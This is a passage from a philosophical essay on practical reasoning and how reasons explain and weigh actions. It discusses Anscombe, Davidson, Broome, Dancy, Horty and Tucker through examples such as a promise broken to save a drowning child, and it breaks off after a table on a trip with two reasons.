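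Her deepest objection is that practical reasoning does not need a logic of its own. Suppose that certain substances make plants grow spectacularly, and that plants will absorb them if they are in the soil. A gardener who wants such growth can work back from that goal and decide to put the substances in the soil. A botanist who finds them there can use the same connections to predict the growth.

On Anscombe's account, the conclusion of practical reasoning is an action, and the premises show what good or use the action is. She describes a man who reflects that vitamin X is good for all men over 60, that pigs' tripes are full of it, that he is over 60 and that here are some pigs' tripes. So he takes some. Nobody would think these premises prove that he will, and Small points out that they don't prove that he should either. He may be a vegetarian, or full, or someone else may have a claim to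 the dish. Even if nothing counts against eating it, he could get his vitamin X from a pill. Anscombe thought that people pursuing an aim usually have such a choice, and that their grounds are still grounds even though they leave it open.

She also excluded wanting from the premises. In one of her examples, someone goes to the Hereford market because it has good Jersey cows. The argument does not need "I want a Jersey cow" as a premise. The want determines how the buyer uses the fact about the market, and Small adds that someone who wanted to ruin the farm might stay away because of the same fact. Davidson's objection treated a desire as a general premise, such as "whatever is pleasant should be pursued", and the contradiction depended on such premises. If a desire is instead an aim, a man can be tempted by pleasure without accepting any such principle.

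Alvarez (2010), in *Reasons for Action and Practical Reasoning*, defends Anscombe's view and allows the premises to include comparisons. Someone whose doctor recommends relaxing activities to lower her blood pressure may reason that skiing relaxes her, and that sailing would too, but is more dangerous and harder to find company for. All of these are premises in her reasoning and reasons for skiing, and together they show what is good about it. A practical argument can therefore mention the alternatives, but Alvarez says it need not, because people often look for a satisfactory means to an end rather than the best one.

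The argument for catching the train shows that it would let the traveller see his friend. The argument for staying shows that he would hear about his mother. Both can be good arguments with true premises. Bridges (2023), in *Beyond ‘Rationalism’*, explains why reasons for belief are different. Evidence that the train leaves at 2.30 is evidence against its leaving at 2.40, because they cannot both be true. A reason for an act depends on an end that the act would serve, and an incompatible act may serve another end, or even the same one. Bridges once made a neighbour a cake to thank him for a kindness. He had the same reason to go out and buy the neighbour a bottle of wine, even if he had time for only one.

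The traveller's decisions can still conflict, since he cannot sensibly decide both to catch the train and to stay at his desk. Anscombe distinguished premises on "active service", whose point someone is acting on, from those in an idle classroom example. If the traveller leaves for the station, only the argument for the train is on active service. The argument for staying may be just as good, but he does not act on it.

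None of this requires him to recite the premises. Anscombe thought Aristotle's examples describe an order in what the agent is doing, and that it would be absurd to read them as descriptions of actual mental processes. She imagines a man who moves his arm to work a pump, pumps to fill a house's cistern with poisoned water, and fills the cistern to poison the people in the house. He knows what each step is for, whether or not he has been thinking about it.

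### Making an omelette

Fritts, in *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations*, uses this order to explain how reasons explain actions. When someone cracks eggs because she is making omelettes, the reason is the larger activity. In the syllogism, the first premise is that activity, the second is that cracking eggs is part of it, and the conclusion is the cracking itself. The reason explains the act by giving it a place in this structure. Fritts compares this to two ice-cream sellers who end up side by side in the middle of a beach. Each gets the largest share of customers possible given where the other stands, which explains their position without any account of the steps that took them there.

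Fritts hopes in this way to meet Davidson's demand that an explanation separate the reasons someone acted on from those she merely had, without appealing to causes. Suppose a woman buying eggs is making omelettes for dinner, planning an Easter egg hunt and writing a philosophy paper that calls for an experiment with eggs. According to Fritts, she buys them for the omelettes if the purchase is part of making omelettes. That depends on facts such as whether she would put the eggs back if her partner called to say he no longer wanted omelettes. The philosopher Sarah Paul has objected that such facts may imply that she acted for a reason without making it true that she did. A causal theorist can at least explain why she would put the eggs back, by saying that her wish for omelettes had caused her to buy them.

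The structure leaves out the reasons against an act. Catching the train is part of seeing off the traveller's friend, but it has no place in his other activity, looking after his mother. In one of Fritts's examples, someone trying to gain weight would like to skip dinner but does not regard this desire as a reason to skip it. That is plausible for a passing wish, but the traveller does regard his mother's illness as a reason to stay.

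### Cake or wine

A critic may say that we have not explained why the traveller caught the train until we explain why he did so rather than wait for the call. The critic is asking for a contrastive explanation, and Fritts agrees that we often expect this of explanations of action. Joseph Raz and Bridges disagree about whether a complete explanation has to be contrastive.

According to Bridges, Raz starts from the claim that people normally find several options supported by reasons, and none more strongly than the others. The options may be equally good, or there may be no way to compare them. Raz therefore rejects what he calls the rationalist conception, on which people typically do what they think their strongest reason supports. The rationalist objects that people's own choices would then be a mystery to them, since they could not explain why they did one thing rather than another. Raz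 replies that their reasons explain part of what they do. The rest is due to the will, the capacity to choose and to act intentionally, which can respond to things outside reason. One of these is what Raz calls a thick desire, an attachment that reason does not require. For example, the man at the bookshops may simply feel drawn to one of them.

Bridges accepts Raz's description of ordinary choice but thinks Raz shares a mistake with the rationalist. Both assume that a complete explanation of an act must include why the agent did not do something else. Bridges imagines a woman who drove downtown and says she went to get a haircut. If a friend asks why she didn't take the train, she can say that the new timetable is inconvenient. If the friend asks why so few trains run, she can blame the mayor's handling of the budget, and the questions could go on to the history of the city's politics. No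 explanation answers every such question, so an explanation can be complete only as an explanation of some particular kind.

According to Bridges, to give the reason for which someone acts is to give the point the act has for her. The haircut was the point of the drive, whether or not the train would have served as well. Often the friend only wants to know that point.

A stricter standard would require the explanation to show why the agent thought the act justified overall. Bridges argues that even such an explanation need not mention the alternatives. Before he made the cake, he considered whether it would interfere with anything else he cared about. He might have promised his wife not to use up the flour, or had a wrist injury that mixing would aggravate. Neither was true, and that was enough to justify making the cake, though the wine would have passed the same test.

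This seems right about the cake, but it is less clear that it refutes Raz. Bridges argues that once an explanation by reasons is complete without the contrast, we have no basis for treating it as part of a larger explanation that must include the contrast. He suspects that Raz is looking for a prior condition of the agent that guarantees the act. But suppose that a man in the same position nearly always prefers baking to shopping. A friend could explain the cake by saying that the man wanted to thank his neighbour and would rather bake than shop. That explanation combines a reason with an inclination, and it answers the contrastive question without guaranteeing that he would bake. Raz could settle for an explanation like that, although he would have to give up the claim that every complete explanation takes this form.

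### Choosing between the friend and the hospital

The cake example involved no conflict between ends. Bridges acknowledges that ends sometimes compete, so that every option would damage at least one of them. The agent then needs some other way to judge that her act is good on the whole, and Bridges leaves open what that is. Such cases led Davidson to say that the syllogism cannot represent weighing.

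Two men might each want to see off a friend while expecting a call from a hospital. They accept the same facts. One catches the 2.30 train to see off his friend, and the other stays at his desk to wait for the call. Each can truthfully say what he acted for, but the other man could have acted on the same argument. So neither argument includes what made them choose differently, and nobody could have used the arguments to predict who would catch the train.

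A defender of the syllogism can answer that "what for?" and "how did you decide?" are different questions, and that we cannot judge how much a reason counts until we see why it is a reason at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* attributes a view of this kind to the philosopher Candace Vogler. She allows that many sorts of consideration organise and control what people do, but holds that they all presuppose reasons that present an act as a step towards an end. However much the goodbye matters to the traveller, it gives him no reason to catch a train that doesn't go to London. Some conflicts also disappear when someone learns a further fact. If the hospital offers to ring at six instead, the train no longer interferes with the call, and the original argument for catching it holds again.

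But the hospital may make no such offer. Suppose the traveller who catches the train reflects that his friend will be away for years, whereas the news will be the same at six as at three. On Alvarez's account, he can add these points as premises, as the skier did with the drawbacks of sailing. The traveller who stays may accept all these points and still think three hours of not knowing would be worse. To reach a decision, the first traveller also needs the premise that seeing his friend matters more. Like the utilitarian with his single principle, he has to finish weighing before he can assert it.

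Anscombe's work suggests a more radical answer, that there may be no argument behind the traveller's choice to reconstruct. She thought that a person may see what an act would bring about, decide to do it, and only by deciding settle that he wants this result. If he does not want it for the sake of anything further, he is not reasoning towards an end.

That could be true of someone who chooses skiing over sailing on a whim. It does not fit the traveller who caught the train, because he had grounds for putting his friend first and might have stayed at his desk if the friend had been coming back in a month. Raz's appeal to the will does not fit him either, since he thought one of his reasons was stronger. If his sister asks why he didn't wait for news of their mother, saying that he went to see a friend will not be enough. He will also have to tell her that the friend was leaving for years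 and that he thought the news could wait until six.

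## A lunch promise and a drowning child: accounts that build in weighing

The traveller who caught the train could tell his sister which of his two reasons was stronger, and why. Several philosophers have tried to build such comparisons into an account of how reasons work, usually starting from one kind of case. Ruth has promised to meet her friend Emma for lunch. On the way, she sees a child drowning in a canal. She jumps in, saves the child and misses lunch. In Nair and Horty's *The Logic of Reasons* (2014), the person in the water is a second friend. In Pietroski's *Prima Facie Obligations, Ceteris Paribus Laws in Moral Theory*, a man on his way to meet a friend at the station finds an injured child in an alley.

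Almost everyone agrees that Ruth should save the child, but philosophers disagree about why. Most of their accounts explain why she *ought* to save the child, not why she did, since she could have done it for some other reason, such as wanting publicity. But if she jumped in because she saw how her reasons compared, an account of how they compared also helps to explain what she did.

### Weights on a balance

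The British philosopher W. D. Ross discussed a very similar case in *The Right and the Good* (1930), in which someone can help the victims of an accident only by breaking a trivial appointment. Carey writes in *When Worlds (moral & causal) Collide* that Ross introduced the concept of a prima facie duty mainly to deal with such conflicts. An act is a prima facie duty if some feature of it, such as keeping a promise, would make it the agent's actual duty if nothing else morally important were involved. Ruth has a prima facie duty to meet Emma and another to save the child. Her actual duty is the act with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness.

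Davidson complained that prima facie claims leave us with something to be said for each option. This is unfair to Ross, who went on to ask what the agent's actual duty was. But Ross gave no rule for weighing prima facie duties against each other. He thought we can be certain of our general prima facie duties, but that our judgement about what to do in a particular case is never more than a probable opinion.

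John Broome, in *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), describes the form that such an explanation takes. In what he calls a weighing explanation, some reasons count for an act and others against it, each has a weight, and the agent ought to perform the act because the reasons for it weigh more. We can borrow some numbers from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons*, where a promise to meet a friend at a café has 25 units of weight and the reason to save a child from a burning building has 100. The numbers are only illustrative, since philosophers disagree about whether reasons have precise weights at all. Suppose Ruth is also wearing a new coat, which counts for 5:

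- For saving the child: 100
- Against saving the child: 25 (the promise) + 5 (the coat) = 30

So she ought to save the child. If the child's hat had been in the canal instead of the child, and fetching it had counted for 10, she ought to have gone to lunch. On this model, a full explanation lists every reason on both sides, with its weight.

The model provides much of what Davidson found missing from the syllogism. The claim that the promise counts for 25 does not contradict the claim that the child counts for 100, just as two of his *pf* judgements do not contradict each other. The totals then show which option wins. If Ruth responds to these weights, they also help predict what she would do in other cases. But the model works only if we can infer what several considerations support together from what each supports alone, and Davidson knew of no general formula for that.

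If we give the child 100 units only because we already think Ruth should jump in, we are just restating our verdict as a number. The numbers explain more if we first set them using other cases, for example by asking what else would justify missing a lunch, and then find that they give the right answer at the canal.

The weights also don't describe how Ruth came to jump, which Broome treats as a separate matter. In *Practical Reasoning and Inference*, he describes practical reasoning as a process in which some of a person's attitudes cause her to form an intention, by way of a rule she follows. Someone who intends to go to a conference, and learns that she can't go without registering, forms the intention to register. Ruth, who intends to save the child and believes she won't unless she jumps in, could reason in the same way to an intention to jump, and this reasoning would contain no weights.

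Elsewhere Broome says that rationality requires people to intend to do what they believe they ought to do. A full explanation of the rescue could then include the weights, Ruth's belief that she ought to save the child, and the intention she formed. Someone who shared her belief but did not intend to help would be irrational. Davidson thought the same of the man who got up to brush his teeth.

### Running in the heat and the rain

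Heat and rain are each a reason not to go for a run. But on a day that is both hot and wet, the rain may cool the runner down, so that together they count for less against running than either would alone, or even count in favour of going. Adding their separate weights, say 10 each for a total of 20 against running, would then give the wrong result.

Examples like this support holism about reasons, which Jonathan Dancy defended in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). On this view, a fact that favours an act in one situation may be neutral or count against the act in another, depending on what else is true. Some facts also matter without being reasons themselves. If Emma had forced Ruth to promise, the coercion might not be a reason to do anything, but it would stop the promise from being one.

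An opponent of holism can reply that the runner's real reason is discomfort, which always counts against running, and that heat and rain only affect how much discomfort the runner will feel. People who like the image of a balance can also accept holism. Tucker (2022), in *A Holist Balance Scale*, argues that models based on scales can handle weights that depend on context. For instance, we could decide that on a hot day the rain counts for 6 in favour of running. With the heat at 10 against, the total is only 4 against. We still add the weights, but most of the reasoning goes into setting them beforehand.

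In *Practical Shape* (2018), Dancy gives an account of reasoning that doesn't involve totals. When someone deliberates well and acts accordingly, he writes, the act is of the sort "most favoured by the considerations rehearsed, taken as a whole". He uses "practical shape" to mean how the features of a situation combine to call for one response. A full explanation of Ruth's rescue would describe that shape, including the child's danger, the promise, and anything that affected how either counted.

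Schwenkler, in *How Can There Be Reasoning to Action?*, objects that people often reason well without finding a most favoured option. He imagines making dinner with sausage, chicken and tofu in the fridge. The children want sausage, but the family had it two nights ago. Chicken is healthy but messy to cook, and tofu is cheap and easy but nobody likes it much. He settles on chicken without having to think that the case for it is stronger. A detective with three equally plausible suspects could not settle on the butler in the same way. Schwenkler also doubts that health, taste, cost and effort can be weighed against one another. If they can't, there may be no fact about which meal is most favoured. A meal only needs enough in its favour and no decisive defect.

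A meal that one of the children is allergic to does have a decisive defect, and Schwenkler thinks that saying how delicious it was would be no defence. His objection is that this meal was a bad thing to cook, not that other meals would have been better. We could explain Ruth's rescue in the same way, without any weighing. One should never go off to lunch while a child drowns, so lunch was not an acceptable option.

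Someone who believes in weighing can test this explanation by changing the case. If keeping the appointment would save five other children, meeting Emma would no longer seem out of the question. That suggests the child's life had a weight all along, even if it was far greater than that of a lunch. Schwenkler could answer that the claim that we have a duty to help five people rather than one is a substantive moral one. He does not say it is false, but he thinks its defenders must argue for it rather than build it into the definition of practical reasoning.

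Dancy (2021), in *Response to Schwenkler*, replies that deliberation sometimes does show one response to be the most suitable. For example, when he decides that a student's paper merits a B+, he gives it a B+. In the dinner case, by contrast, the cook reasons his way to a list of options, has no further reason to prefer one of them, and so just picks one. Like the man at the two bookshops, he has a reason for whichever choice he makes, but on Dancy's view he can't reason his way to that choice. Dancy also denies that "most favoured" means "best". He doesn't think a reason for an act has to make the act better, so he rejects the suggestion that he is committed to maximising value.

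Ruth's case looks more like the student's paper than the dinner. So Schwenkler's criticism limits how widely Dancy's standard applies more than it undermines the standard in her case.

The grading example also shows how little an agent has to think. Dancy says he might go straight from the qualities of the paper to the grade, without first judging that it merits a B+ overall. The fact that he knows of no mitigating factors that would justify a different grade may be among the reasons *why* he gives it a B+, but it is not among his reasons *for* doing so. Ruth can likewise go straight from seeing the child to jumping. That nobody else was close enough to help may be part of why she jumped, even if she responded only to the child's danger.

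Davidson's contradiction depends on universal principles that a holist does without, so it does not arise for the holist. But Dancy's account explains little more about weighing than Davidson's does. We can know that the situation as a whole most favours the rescue without knowing how the danger and the promise combined to produce that result. And if the force of any reason can change with its context, knowing why Ruth broke this promise may not help us predict whether she will keep the next one.

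### Two rules and a priority

The American philosopher John Horty tries to say exactly how reasons interact. He uses default logic, which computer scientists developed for defeasible inference. In *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), a paper whose title he reused for a book in 2012, he represents reasons by means of default rules. Such a rule leads from a premise to a conclusion unless something defeats it. Ruth has two:

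- The lunch rule: if Ruth has promised to meet Emma, she is to meet Emma.
- The rescue rule: if a child is drowning, she is to save the child.

The rescue rule has the higher priority. Ruth also knows that she has promised to meet Emma, that a child is drowning, and that she can't both save the child and meet Emma.

She now has to find a set of rules to act on. Horty tests each candidate set by applying four labels:

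- A rule is *triggered* if its premise follows from the facts and the conclusions of the rules in the set.
- It is *conflicted* if the facts and those conclusions rule out its own conclusion.
- It is *defeated* if a triggered rule with higher priority has a conclusion that is incompatible with its own.
- It is *binding* if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

In a simple case like this one, an acceptable set contains exactly the rules that are binding when Ruth adopts it. There are four sets to test:

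| Rules Ruth adopts | Lunch rule | Rescue rule |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Triggered, defeated | Triggered, binding |
| Lunch rule only | Triggered, defeated | Triggered, conflicted |
| Both | Triggered, conflicted, defeated | Triggered, conflicted |
| Rescue rule only | Triggered, conflicted, defeated | Triggered, binding |

If Ruth adopts neither rule, the rescue rule is binding but missing from her set, so she has to add it. Once she adds it, it is still binding and the lunch rule is still defeated, so she can stop. No other set passes the test. So she ought to save the child, and a full explanation of why consists of the facts, both rules and their order of priority.

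For Horty, a reason is the premise of a triggered rule. The lunch rule is triggered in every row, so the promise is a reason to meet Emma in each one, although it never leads to the conclusion that Ruth should go.

This avoids Davidson's contradiction, because a defeated rule yields no conclusion about what to do. Nair and Horty show why two conflicting conclusions would be a serious problem. Suppose that Ruth ought to meet Emma and also ought not to meet her. From the first, it seems to follow that she ought to meet Emma or throw her into the canal, since meeting her would satisfy that requirement. But because she also ought not to meet Emma, she ought to throw her into the canal. The argument uses only two principles, both of which seem harmless in ordinary cases: we ought to do whatever is entailed by what we ought to do, and if we ought to do each of two compatible things, we ought to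 do both.

Horty's rules represent some of the structure that the image of a balance leaves out. Before Ruth can choose between lunch and the rescue, she has to decide whether she could do both, and Nair and Horty point out that this may itself require weighing reasons. For example, she might think a bus would get her to the restaurant in time but doubt whether it is running. If she concludes that she can do both, the two rules no longer conflict.

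But the priorities have to come from outside the logic. Horty shows how further default rules can set them, such as a rule that danger to life comes before social engagements, but someone has to supply those rules too. If neither rule has priority, the logic may leave the choice open. Suppose two children are drowning on opposite sides of the canal and Ruth can reach only one. Each rescue rule passes the test on its own, so there are two acceptable sets.

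Horty's theory also cannot easily represent several small reasons that together outweigh a large one, because a rule is defeated only when a single rule beats it. For the runner, we could add a rule for when it is both hot and wet, but to write it we would already have to know what heat and rain support together. Nair and Horty list this problem, which they call reason accrual, among those the theory has not dealt with adequately.

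### Outweighed or undercut

A reason can also fail when no stronger reason opposes it. The philosopher John Pollock drew attention to this, and Nair and Horty illustrate it with a creature called Tweety. Eric says that Tweety is a bird, which is a reason to think that Tweety can fly. If Rachael adds that Tweety is a penguin, she provides a stronger reason to think that he can't. Pollock called this rebutting. But suppose Rachael says instead that Eric can't tell birds from other things. She then removes the reason for thinking that Tweety is a bird, without giving any reason to think that he isn't one. Pollock called this undercutting.

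Promises can fail in this way too. Suppose that before Ruth reaches the canal, Emma sends her a message releasing her from the promise. Ruth then has no promise to keep, even though nothing outweighed it. Horty represents undercutting with rules about other rules. One rule can have the conclusion that another is out of consideration, and then the other rule can't be triggered. If Emma's message takes the lunch rule out of consideration, no rule opposes the rescue rule.

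Horty treats Raz's exclusionary reasons in much the same way. These are second-order reasons not to act on certain other reasons, like Smith's glasses of wine. In one of Raz's examples, Colin has promised his wife to decide about their son's education solely in the son's interests. If Colin pays for a private school, he will have to stay in his job and won't be able to write the book he longs to write. Because of the promise, he is not to take the book into account, however much it matters to him. The promise doesn't have to outweigh the book to have this effect.

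Exclusion and undercutting are probably not the same. After Emma's message, Ruth's promise gives her no reason to go to lunch. Colin still has a reason to keep himself free to write, and he may well regret that he can't. He has only promised not to act on that reason when he chooses a school. A logic that removes both reasons from consideration may get both decisions right, but it doesn't show that Colin gave something up.

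### Reasons that permit and reasons that require

So far each reason has had one kind of strength, either a weight or a place in an order of priority. Joshua Gert argued that each reason has two kinds. Tucker (2022), who follows him, defines a reason's justifying weight as, roughly, how good it is at making an act permissible, and its requiring weight as how good it is at making a permissible act required.

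*The Weight of Reasons*, Tucker's most recent and fullest treatment, gives the example of someone who could buy a nice dinner out or do more good by giving the money to an effective charity. Most people think either would be all right. But on a single scale, the option with the heavier reasons is required. In *Weighing Reasons Against*, Tucker (2021) traces the problem to the model's assumption that a reason can make an act permissible only to the extent that it also makes the alternative impermissible. Enjoying a dinner is a good enough reason to go out, but it doesn't make staying at home wrong.

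Tucker (2020), in *The Dual Scale Model of Weighing Reasons*, therefore uses two scales. On one, we compare the justifying weight of the reasons for an act with the requiring weight of the reasons for the alternative, and the act is permissible if the justifying weight is at least as great. On the other, we test the alternative in the same way. Suppose the dinner has a justifying weight of 50 and a requiring weight of 5, while the donation has 60 and 30. The dinner is permissible because 50 is more than 30, and the donation because 60 is more than 5, so neither is required.

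In Ruth's case the extra weight makes no difference. If the promise has 25 units of each kind and the child's danger has 100, going to lunch is impermissible and saving the child is required. But suppose the current is so strong that Ruth would be badly injured in the rescue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case from Frances Kamm, in which saving a child from a burning building means severe burns. If Ruth's only options were to attempt the rescue or stand on the bank, she would be permitted to stand there. But she can also go to lunch, and if she isn't going to attempt the rescue, it seems that she should keep her promise. This is puzzling because the child's 100 units outweigh the promise's 25, and her reason for standing on the bank is at least as weighty as the 100, yet the promise seems to override that reason.

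One way to solve the puzzle is to let a reason's weight depend on which options we are comparing. Avoiding injury might count for 500 in favour of the bank over the rescue, but it counts for nothing in favour of the bank over lunch, since Ruth would be equally safe in the restaurant. With only one kind of weight, though, 500 against 100 would make it wrong to attempt the rescue, when it would be heroic. Suppose instead that her safety has a justifying weight of 500 but a requiring weight of only 20:

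| Option | Alternative | Justifying weight for the option | Requiring weight for the alternative | Does the option survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | Bank | 100 | 20 | Yes |
| Rescue | Lunch | 100 | 25 + 20 = 45 | Yes |
| Lunch | Rescue | 25 + 500 = 525 | 100 | Yes |
| Lunch | Bank | 25 | 0 | Yes |
| Bank | Rescue | 500 | 100 | Yes |
| Bank | Lunch | 0 | 25 | No |

Ruth may attempt the rescue or go to lunch, but she may not stand on the bank. *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes this side of Tucker's theory as a tournament, in which an option is permissible only if no other option beats it. In his book, Tucker argues that the fundamental model has a scale for each alternative. He mostly uses two scales because the full model becomes tedious with many options.

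Davidson asked how someone could judge one act better than another when there were reasons on both sides. Tucker can answer that and also explain why people are sometimes permitted to choose the act that does less good. But even a complete list of Ruth's reasons at the dangerous canal, with both of Tucker's weights for each, would not explain why she jumped in rather than going to lunch, because her reasons allowed either. We would have to add something about her, such as her courage, or accept that she simply chose, as Schwenkler's cook chose the chicken.

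The weights remain unexplained. Tucker acknowledges that a theory of weighing by itself is like an equation whose variables have not been filled in. Berker, in *A Reason Itself Neither Requires nor Permits*, doubts that reasons have these two kinds of weight. He argues that the distinction is not legitimate and that the parallel definitions philosophers use to introduce it fail. It is not obvious what it means for a single reason to have an amount of requiring weight, since whether an act is required depends on all the reasons together. But anyone who rejects the distinction still has to explain why we may go out to dinner, which a single scale of weight doesn't do.

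### The apology to Emma

Ruth was right to miss lunch, but she will still apologise to Emma. Ross thought that someone who rightly breaks a promise feels compunction, though not shame, and has a duty to make it up to the other person somehow. This is easy to understand if the promise kept its weight and the child's danger outweighed it, or, in Horty's terms, if the lunch rule was triggered but defeated. If the danger had undercut the promise, Ruth would owe Emma no more than if Emma had released her from it.

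The apology is not conclusive evidence, however, because people also apologise when a cancelled train makes them late and they had no decision to make. Emma sat alone in a restaurant for an hour, and that may call for an apology whatever weight the promise had in the decision at the canal.

Whether the promise belongs in the explanation depends on what we want to explain. Broome's account of why Ruth ought to save the child includes the promise as a reason that was outweighed. The promise was no part of Ruth's own reason for jumping in, which was the child's danger. She may not have thought of Emma until she was out of the water, in which case even a complete account of her deliberation would not mention the promise to meet for lunch. But anyone trying to predict when Ruth will break a promise needs to know that she made this one.

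When Emma asks what happened, Ruth can just say that a child was drowning, because Emma doesn't need to hear that a child's life matters more than lunch. The traveller, however, had to tell his sister how his reasons compared, since she might have ranked them differently.

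## A trip with two reasons for it: finding the one acted on

Ruth's two reasons favoured different acts, so anyone who saw her jump into the canal could tell which reason had prevailed. When both reasons favour the same act, an observer can't tell this from the act alone. In *Why are people often rational?*, Capraru imagines a woman, Amelie, who has two reasons to travel to Chicago. She could meet Carol there, and she could meet Steve. She goes, but only to meet Carol.

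### Davidson's challenge

Davidson used this kind of possibility against philosophers who denied that reasons are causes. Some of them held that a reason explains an act by fitting it into a familiar pattern. A. I. Melden's example was a driver who raises his arm to signal. The driver is approaching a turn, he knows that he ought to signal and how to do it, and his arm goes up. Davidson replied that this doesn't tell us why he raised his arm, since he could have known all of this and been waving to a friend.

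The same gap appears in Amelie's case. She wants to meet Carol and also wants to meet Steve, and she believes that going to Chicago will allow her to do each. Either desire, with its matching belief, would justify the trip, so justification cannot be what makes meeting Carol the reason she went. Davidson challenged his opponents to say what does. His own answer was that her desire to meet Carol and the matching belief caused her to go, while the desire and belief about Steve did not.

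Capraru uses "reason selector" for whatever makes a reason the one acted on, and describes several attempts to find one other than causation. Carl Ginet proposed the intention that accompanies the act. On his view, Amelie is going because of Carol if, as she travels, she intends to meet Carol by travelling, even if that intention didn't cause the journey. Ginet limits this claim to free actions and is willing to accept that reasons cause actions that aren't free.

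Amelie may also plan to see Steve once she is in town, so the intention that matters must be about what the journey is for. A critic could ask whether Ginet has explained that fact or only restated it. George Wilson and Scott Sehon accept something close to a restatement. They hold that Amelie travels *in order to* meet Carol, and that such purposes cannot be reduced to causes. Capraru points out that a defender of the causal view can reasonably deny that irreducible purposes exist.

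Julia Tanney and Giuseppina D'Oro hold that the reason for an act is the one that makes most sense of it. Capraru thinks this makes people too rational. The man who got up to brush his teeth would have acted on the best of reasons, and so would anyone who puts off work or drinks too much. Two observers who knew different things about Amelie might also find that different reasons made most sense of her trip, and her motive would then depend on which of them we asked.

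Critics often object that noncausal accounts of action cannot explain how someone acts for a certain reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will*. But to Capraru, Ginet's answer in particular seems good enough to meet this challenge, so anyone who thinks that reasons are causes needs a better argument.

### Why people so often do what they have reason to do

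Capraru's argument starts from the familiar observation that people usually do what they have a strong reason to do, unless they have a stronger reason against it. We rely on this whenever we predict what someone will do. If reasons tend to cause the acts they favour, that would explain the pattern, which otherwise looks like an enormous coincidence.

Opponents could say that it is just a basic fact. Wilson says this about one part of it, that someone with no objective in view will not even try to act. But Capraru thinks there is more to explain. People who have no reason to do something would probably have done it if given a strong enough one, and this responsiveness comes and goes for causes we can identify. For example, someone short of sleep eats a large meringue pie for lunch that was meant for the evening's guests. The next day, after a good night's sleep, the same person eats sensibly.

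Reasons and acts might instead both be effects of something else, perhaps a mechanism that cognitive science has yet to discover. Capraru concedes that finding such a mechanism would answer the argument. Or perhaps intentions cause acts, and people form their intentions in the light of their reasons. Capraru asks what "in the light of" means. If it means that reasons cause intentions, then reasons still cause acts, by way of intentions.

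That seems a good reply on behalf of the claim that reasons are causes. Capraru also defends a stronger claim, that a reason is the one acted on because it causes the act. Capraru argues that if something else, such as Ginet's intention, determined which reason was acted on, we would need to explain why that intention is always present when the reason causes the act. But a follower of Ginet who accepts that reasons are causes can explain this. Amelie's wish to meet Carol caused her to intend to meet Carol by travelling, and she acted on that intention. The intention and the causation would then occur together in ordinary cases, and the intention could still be what makes her wish to meet Carol the reason she acted on.

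The argument also does little to show which reason Amelie acted on. It concerns the general pattern of reasons and acts, and her trip fits that pattern whether she went for Carol, for Steve or for both. At most it gives us grounds to think that some causal fact distinguishes her reason involving Carol from her reason involving Steve.

### Could Amelie have gone for only one of them?

A causal theory may seem to make Amelie's case impossible. If desires push people towards acts, her desire to meet Steve should push her towards Chicago too. Vogelmann (2021) raises this problem in *Willing and Wanting* with the example of Mary, who volunteers at a soup kitchen because it will relieve suffering. She also wants a university place and knows that volunteering improves her chances, but that is not why she does it. Someone who thinks of desires as forces will be inclined to say that Mary's motive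 is really a compound of both considerations.

Vogelmann replies that we constantly assume otherwise. A rich woman may want her partner to stay with her out of love alone, not out of love and financial interest. She isn't asking him to stop caring about money or to forget that she has it. People are also grateful to a benefactor who knew that helping would be satisfying, as long as the benefactor didn't help for the sake of that satisfaction. Vogelmann concludes that agents must be able to settle what their acts aim at, and he calls this capacity the will. Following Pamela Hieronymi, he holds that the reasons someone acts on are those that settled, for that person, the question of whether to act.

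These examples are good evidence that people care about acting from one motive alone and believe they can, but weaker evidence that anyone does. Vogelmann allows that a smoker who believes he gave up only for his health might later discover that his motive had been mixed. A defender of the causal view can also account for Mary's case without a separate capacity. Most of a person's desires are inactive at any given moment, and Mary's wish for a university place could be one of these even though it favours what she is doing.

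Davidson thought that people normally know their own reasons without evidence or observation, but his example of the poisoner shows that he thought they could be mistaken. He considered mistakes especially likely when one motive pleases the agent and the other does not. Amelie would be at risk of such a mistake if, say, she disliked the thought of crossing the country for Steve.

A more general doubt applies to claims such as "I went because of Carol, not because of Steve". If we ask why Amelie went rather than staying at home, either visit would be an answer, since she could make each in Chicago and not at home. So "not because of Steve" must be a claim about how she came to go. People often make such claims sincerely, but a sincere speaker is reporting the conscious part of her reasoning, which gives her no special authority about what actually moved her. Davidson's argument starts from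 cases in which someone has two reasons and acts on only one. If the doubt is sound, we cannot establish by asking people that there are such cases. Reasons may still be causes, since a person can be wrong about what moved her only if something did.

### Taking one reason away

The obvious test is whether Amelie would still be travelling if she were not meeting Carol. Fritts includes a test of this kind in her account of explanation. As Capraru applies it, Amelie is travelling because of Carol if the answer is no.

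Backup reasons are a problem for the test. Fritts considers a woman who sincerely says she is going to a stall to buy eggs for omelettes, but is really going because she is attracted to the stallholder. If the stallholder had the day off, it seems that she would still go, for the omelettes, and the test would then wrongly exclude her real reason. Fritts answers that the omelettes do not currently motivate her, and that something else about her would have to change before they did. So in the situation most like the actual one, where only the stallholder is missing, she stays at home.

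Capraru offers a case that this answer does not cover. A supermarket takes 30% off avocados every Thursday, and a shopper sets out to buy some. He is also running out of Greek yoghurt, which would have been reason enough to go, but he never thinks of it because the avocados came to mind first. If the sale had been cancelled, he would have consulted a checklist, as he always does when unsure whether to go, and found yoghurt on it. So he would have gone anyway, although the avocados were his only reason for going.

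This is also awkward for some versions of the causal view. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, the avocados did not cause the trip. Capraru acknowledges that theories of causation that rely on such conditions face the same kind of counterexample. A defender of the causal view can look instead at the steps that led to the trip. The thought of avocados led to the decision, and the yoghurt played no part in it.

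Removing one reason can mislead us even when both reasons played a part. Suppose Amelie goes if the reasons for the trip outweigh the reasons against. This time, visiting Carol and visiting Steve each count for 3. The only reason against is the fare, which counts for 2 on a cheap day and 4 on an expensive day.

| Reasons for the trip | Total weight for | Fare counts for 2 | Fare counts for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
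| Carol and Steve | 6 | Goes | Goes |
| Carol only | 3 | Goes | Stays |
| Steve only | 3 | Goes | Stays |
| Neither | 0 | Stays | Stays |

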